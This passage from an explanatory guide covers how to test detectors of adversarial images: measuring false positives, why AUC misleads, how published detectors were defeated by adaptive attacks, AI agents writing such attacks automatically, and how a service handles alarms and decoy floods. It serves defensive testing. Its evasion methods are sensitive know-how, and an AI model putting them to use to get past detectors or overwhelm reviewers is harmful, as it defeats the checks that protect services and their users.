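A lower limit on false positives takes far more clean images to test. By the rule of 30, measuring a false positive rate of 2% to within 30% takes about 1,500 images, while a rate of 0.01% takes about 300,000. The images should also come from the service's own customers, including those who use old phones or take photos in dim rooms, or the real rate may be several times the measured one.

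The third step should use attacks of a different kind from those in training. For example, if the detector was trained on faint changes to the whole image, the tester could use patches. The tester should count only altered images that fool the classifier, because catching a failed attack prevents no harm.

### How an average over thresholds misleads

A detector's AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold in use.

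Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false positive rate. Suppose one detector scores every attacked image higher than 80% of clean images and lower than the other 20%. Its AUC is 80%, but a threshold that flags only 5% of clean images is above every attacked image's score, so the detector catches no attacks. Another detector scores 60% of attacked images above every clean image and can't distinguish the other 40% from clean ones. Its AUC is also 80% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), but it catches 62% of attacks at the same 5% false positive rate.

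In one test on photographs of house numbers, the detector in *Learning to Verify* had an AUC of 71.5% but caught only 2.4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, about half as many as flagging 5% of images at random would have caught.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a detector is useful. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags clean images, or useless if it flags many of them. They recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. A busy service also needs the detection rate at the false positive rate it can tolerate, since a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million clean images.

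### Ten detectors that failed in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers in 2017. Three used a second neural network, three used a statistical method that breaks an image into its main patterns of variation, two compared the distributions of clean and attacked images, and two checked whether the classifier's answer survived blurring or random changes to the network. They tested against attackers who didn't know about the detector, attackers who knew only its design and had to practise on a copy, and attackers who knew everything about it.

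Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even when the attacker didn't know about them. Fully informed attackers defeated all ten. Five made no difference to how much an attacker had to change an image, three made a slight difference, and two made a difference only on simple images such as handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the changes needed to defeat each detector were still invisible to people.

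The performance of the detector by Metzen and colleagues depended heavily on the attack. Carlini and Wagner built their own version, which caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade detection, the best version they could train caught 81% but flagged 28% of clean images. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it by making changes about a third larger.

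Another detector worked on handwritten digits because the usual attacks leave faint marks on the pixels around the edge of the image, which are almost always exactly black in the originals. An attacker could avoid changing those pixels, and on CIFAR-10 there was no such difference between original and attacked images. Kernel density estimation also worked on digits, but on CIFAR-10 it rated the attacked image as more ordinary than the original 80% of the time.

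The most resistant detector classified each image 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and flagged the image if the answers varied. When Carlini and Wagner first tried an attack designed to evade this check, the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They then worked out why the attack was failing and designed another, which succeeded 98% of the time. A developer who had stopped testing after the first attack could have honestly reported that the detector worked fairly well.

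Keeping the trained detector secret did not help much. In one test on images of digits, the attacker trained a copy of the detector on different images and used it to design the attack. The resulting images fooled the real detector 98% of the time.

The original tests missed these weaknesses mainly because they used weak attacks by people who weren't trying to evade the detector, and often used only handwritten digits. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak detectors didn't help either, since informed attackers could defeat the combination almost as easily as the individual detectors. Combining detectors did help in NIST's tests of photographs and masks, but nobody had designed those fakes to beat the combination.

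### Thirteen defences that failed in 2020

By 2020, most developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports successful attacks on all 13 defences it examined from leading conferences, although nearly all had already been tested this way. The defences included both robust classifiers and detectors, and the developers of 12 confirmed the results.

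One detector added random noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores changed too much. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Standard attacks tend to produce images that are either barely misclassified, and so sensitive to noise, or misclassified with unusual confidence, and the detector recognised both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues made altered images whose classifications were as stable and as confident as those of ordinary images, and the detector caught none of them.

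A similar detector also measured how many steps it took to change the classifier's answer. Its developers had tested it using an attack with a complicated four-part objective and software that left out a standard step. In their results, two attacks that normally perform within a few percentage points of each other had succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, which was a sign that something was wrong. A simpler attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without setting off any alarms.

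A third detector used a separate adversarially trained network for each class. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had done almost everything right, but the developers' attack spent effort on fooling networks that did not affect the final decision. With 5% of clean images flagged, correcting the attack lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for the other. Even the better version did worse than ordinary adversarial training without a detector.

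These failures had different causes, so developers cannot all rely on the same attack to test their defences. Tramèr and colleagues note that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so withstanding earlier attacks is only a basic check.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) defeated four more detectors in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. One defence had weak spots planted in its classifier to lure attackers into making changes that the detector would recognise. Its developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded. The new attack succeeded every time when the detector's false positive rate was 5%, and 93% of the time when it was 50%. Earlier attacks had often used up the perturbation budget by continuing to target the classifier or the detector after already fooling it.

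### Checking the attack

A failed attack may mean that the detector is good or that the attack is bad. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists several ways to tell. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step. A larger budget should lead to more successes, and with a very large one the classifier should do no better than guessing. An attack designed for the detector should beat one that doesn't take it into account. The informed attack on the LID score appears to fail this last check, because it did worse than the ordinary one.

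Testing with several attacks is better than testing with one, provided the tester combines the results image by image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends using the most successful attack on each image. Suppose three attacks each defeat the system on 30% of images. Their average success rate is 30%, but if they all succeed on different images, an attacker who can try all three succeeds on 90%.

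### A worked example from November 2026

*Learning to Verify*, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, gives a good example of a detector trained and tested against informed attacks. The classifier stays fixed, and a second network, the verifier, starts as a copy of it. For each new image, the classifier picks a label and the verifier assigns a probability to that label. If the classifier answers "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 3%, the anomaly score is 97%.

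During training, the software generates altered images that fool the classifier and prevent the verifier from identifying the correct label. It also makes the internal activity these images produce resemble a typical pattern, or "signature", for the wrong class. The verifier then learns to give the images their original labels. The signatures are needed only in training, so each new image requires only one run of each network.

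Vashagh and Razavi-Far held out 15% of the training images for setting thresholds. They chose a separate threshold for each label so that about 5% of clean images with that label would exceed it. On new clean images, the false positive rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

They then attacked the classifier and verifier together. The verifier had trained on PGD but not on the other attacks, including CW, which limits the Euclidean size of the change. Each test used 1,000 altered images that had fooled the classifier, and the table gives averages over three training runs. SVHN contains house numbers, and STL-10, like CIFAR-10, contains animals and vehicles.

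| Images | Informed attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives | Missed with the thresholds in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 79.1% | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 64.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | PGD | 80.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SVHN | CW | 71.5% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 79.9% | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| STL-10 | CW | 87.9% | 47.2% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

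The last two columns don't add up to 100% because the thresholds differ between labels. Two other attacks with the same per-pixel limit gave almost the same results as PGD.

The verifier missed more than half of the PGD attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested four simpler detectors, including the classifier's confidence and a version of the Mahalanobis distance, and each missed 97% to 100% of the attacks designed for it. Nearly all of the verifier's advantage came from training it against informed attackers. Without that training, its miss rate in one CIFAR-10 test rose from 53.8% to 99.8%.

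The signatures were less useful. The verifier missed 51.1% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 without them, compared with 57.2% with them. They mainly helped the verifier label clean images correctly.

The verifier failed almost completely against CW on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which may be partly due to the size of the attack budget. The verifier was trained on changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, which for these small images means a Euclidean change of at most 1.74, while CW was allowed up to 3.0. STL-10 images are originally larger, at 96 by 96 pixels, so the same training limit allows a change of up to 5.2. If the test used that size, CW's budget was comparatively small on STL-10, which would help explain why the verifier did so much better there. A buyer should therefore ask about every measure of distance that a real attacker could use.

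The table can also help set a threshold. If a million images include 100 attacks like the CIFAR-10 PGD ones, a false positive rate of 1% gives about 22 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. Raising the rate to 5% catches about 17 more attacks but adds 40,000 false alarms, or about 2,300 for each extra attack caught. At $2 per review, the higher rate is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs more than about $4,600.

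### The combined error

The final report should include how often the classifier and detector fail as one system. Tramèr's "robust risk with detection" measures this. Bryniarski and colleagues use a practical version, which is the share of attacks that fool the classifier and evade the detector when the false positive rate is fixed, for example at 5%.

For the verifier on CIFAR-10 against PGD, ordinary error (about 7%), false positives (5.6%) and missed attacks (57.2%) add up to about 70%, so by the earlier bound the system is robust on at least roughly 30% of images. The most robust classifier on the public leaderboard classifies 75.3% of images correctly at the same attack budget, without rejecting any. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the verifier, because classifiers near the record needed far more training data. But it also favors the verifier, because the leaderboard's attacks may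 produce any wrong label, which is easier than producing the particular one required in each of the verifier's tests.

The same sum is a poor basis for setting the threshold. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise* (2021) chooses the threshold that minimizes it, which treats a percentage point of false alarms as no worse than a percentage point of missed attacks. In the million-image example, a point of false alarms affects about 10,000 honest users, while a point of missed attacks lets one attacker through.

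A single combined figure can also hide the images that are easiest to attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave the wrong label to 1% of a robust classifier's training images, choosing ones that were already easy to confuse. Ordinary attacks on the classifier succeeded 36.8% of the time, but small changes restored the original label for 91.1% of the planted images that the classifier had learned to mislabel. They chose these images for their weakness, so the 91.1% doesn't show how common such cases are, but a tester can look for them by reporting the detector's results separately for each label, camera and group of users.

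### How far AI agents can run the test

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated. AutoAttack, the best automatic tool at the time, had been used on four of the defences they attacked. On two of those, it only partly succeeded, while their own attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also couldn't be applied directly to many detectors.

AI agents can now do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 51 working versions of published defences, including detectors, and 24 simplified ones from a training course. An agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to write an attack that cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half. In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the published defences. In the conference version that July, Anthropic's Opus 4 broke 30%, and several agents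 together broke 37%, along with 87% of the simplified defences.

Much of the gap arises because research code is hard to work with. The best agent in March got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, obtained usable gradients for 22, and completed a standard multi-step attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences that relied on an old version of the TensorFlow software library. A company testing its own detector can give the agent clean, working code, so its detector may be closer to the training exercises than to the published defences. But the benchmark mixes detectors with other defences, so the rates for detectors alone could differ.

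These agents are also out of date, and current ones would probably break more. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues this kind of automated research should be the minimum test for any defence.

In the March tests, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a company can afford to run an agent after every change to its system. An attacker who gets hold of the detector can afford it too. The company finds a real weakness if the agent succeeds but learns much less if it fails, so a service with a lot to lose should still hire people who specialise in such attacks.

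### Responding to an alarm

Because most alarms are false, the response to an alarm matters as much as the threshold. The table compares four responses to the 19,998 false alarms in the earlier example, using illustrative costs.

| Response | Cost of the false alarms | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $200,000, if one person in ten leaves and each was worth $100 | Send obvious fakes in someone else's name to lock them out |
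| Ask for another image | About 170 hours of users' time, at 30 seconds each | Use the extra tries to learn what gets through |
| Ask for a second factor | $2,000, if one person in 20 needs $2 of help from staff | Steal the phone or take over its number |
| Send to a person | $40,000, at $2 each | Flood the reviewers with decoys |

Asking for a second factor is the cheapest response here, and a better forgery won't defeat it because the check doesn't depend on the image. It works only for people who have already registered a second factor. Refusing the request makes most sense where a successful attack would do great harm and honest users have another way to get the service, such as visiting a branch.

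Asking for another image can remove most false alarms. If the second image had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, only about 400 of the 19,998 honest people would fail twice. If the detector again caught 90% of attacks, 81 of the original 100 attackers would fail twice, so about one in six of the remaining alarms would be real. But 19 attackers would get through instead of ten. In practice, a person in a dim room may well fail again, and an attacker may come back with a better forgery.

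Unlimited tries are dangerous even if the attacker learns nothing from them. One of the 13 defences from 2020 used random numbers in its calculations and mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5% per try, an attacker who sent the same image 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A service should limit the number of tries and avoid revealing which check an image failed.

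An attacker can flood human reviewers with fakes. Suppose the reviewers can check 25,000 images a day and normally receive about 20,000. An attacker who sends 30,000 crude fakes raises the total to 50,000, twice what they can check. If the company accepts the unchecked images, a careful forgery hidden among the fakes has a 50% chance of skipping review. If it holds them, the attack delays thousands of honest customers. An attacker could also continue until the company raises the threshold or turns the detector off.

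It is better to review the images behind the potentially costliest decisions first, rather than those with the highest scores, because crude fakes will score highest. The company should also limit how many images one account or device can add to the queue. For costly decisions, it should hold images until someone has checked them, and it needs a plan for bringing in more reviewers.

### Monitoring and retesting

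Tracking the total number of alarms is useful mainly for spotting changes in ordinary images. With 20,000 false alarms a day, chance alone typically moves the daily total by about 140. If the number of attacks doubled from 100 to 200 a day, the detector would raise only 90 more alarms, too few to stand out from this variation. A jump of 1,000 is more likely to come from a new phone model, a change in image compression or a flood of decoys. Breaking the total down by device, app version and user group helps find the cause.

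The company can check whether the detector still catches attacks by sending known fakes through the live system. If it submits 300 a month and the detector normally flags 90% of them, chance alone is very unlikely to bring the number flagged below 255. Mixing some fakes into the reviewers' queue also shows whether the reviewers are still paying attention. The fakes need regular updating because they only reveal weaknesses to attacks the company already knows about. To find other attacks, the company has to trace losses such as unpaid loans back to the images that made them possible.

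The company should repeat the test whenever the classifier, the camera software or the detector changes. Replacing the classifier alone can ruin a detector, as in the GraphRectify study, where reused detectors did worse than guessing. A new camera or a different mix of customers may need only a new threshold. The company should also retest when researchers publish a relevant attack, when a cheap new forgery tool appears, or when the service starts handling larger sums.

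After developers fix a weakness in a detector, they also need to test the detector with a new attack. Running the old attack again shows only that the fix stops that attack. Someone, preferably a person who didn't build the detector, has to study the repaired version and look for a new way past it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, and compares a final attack of this kind to testing a classifier on images it has never seen.
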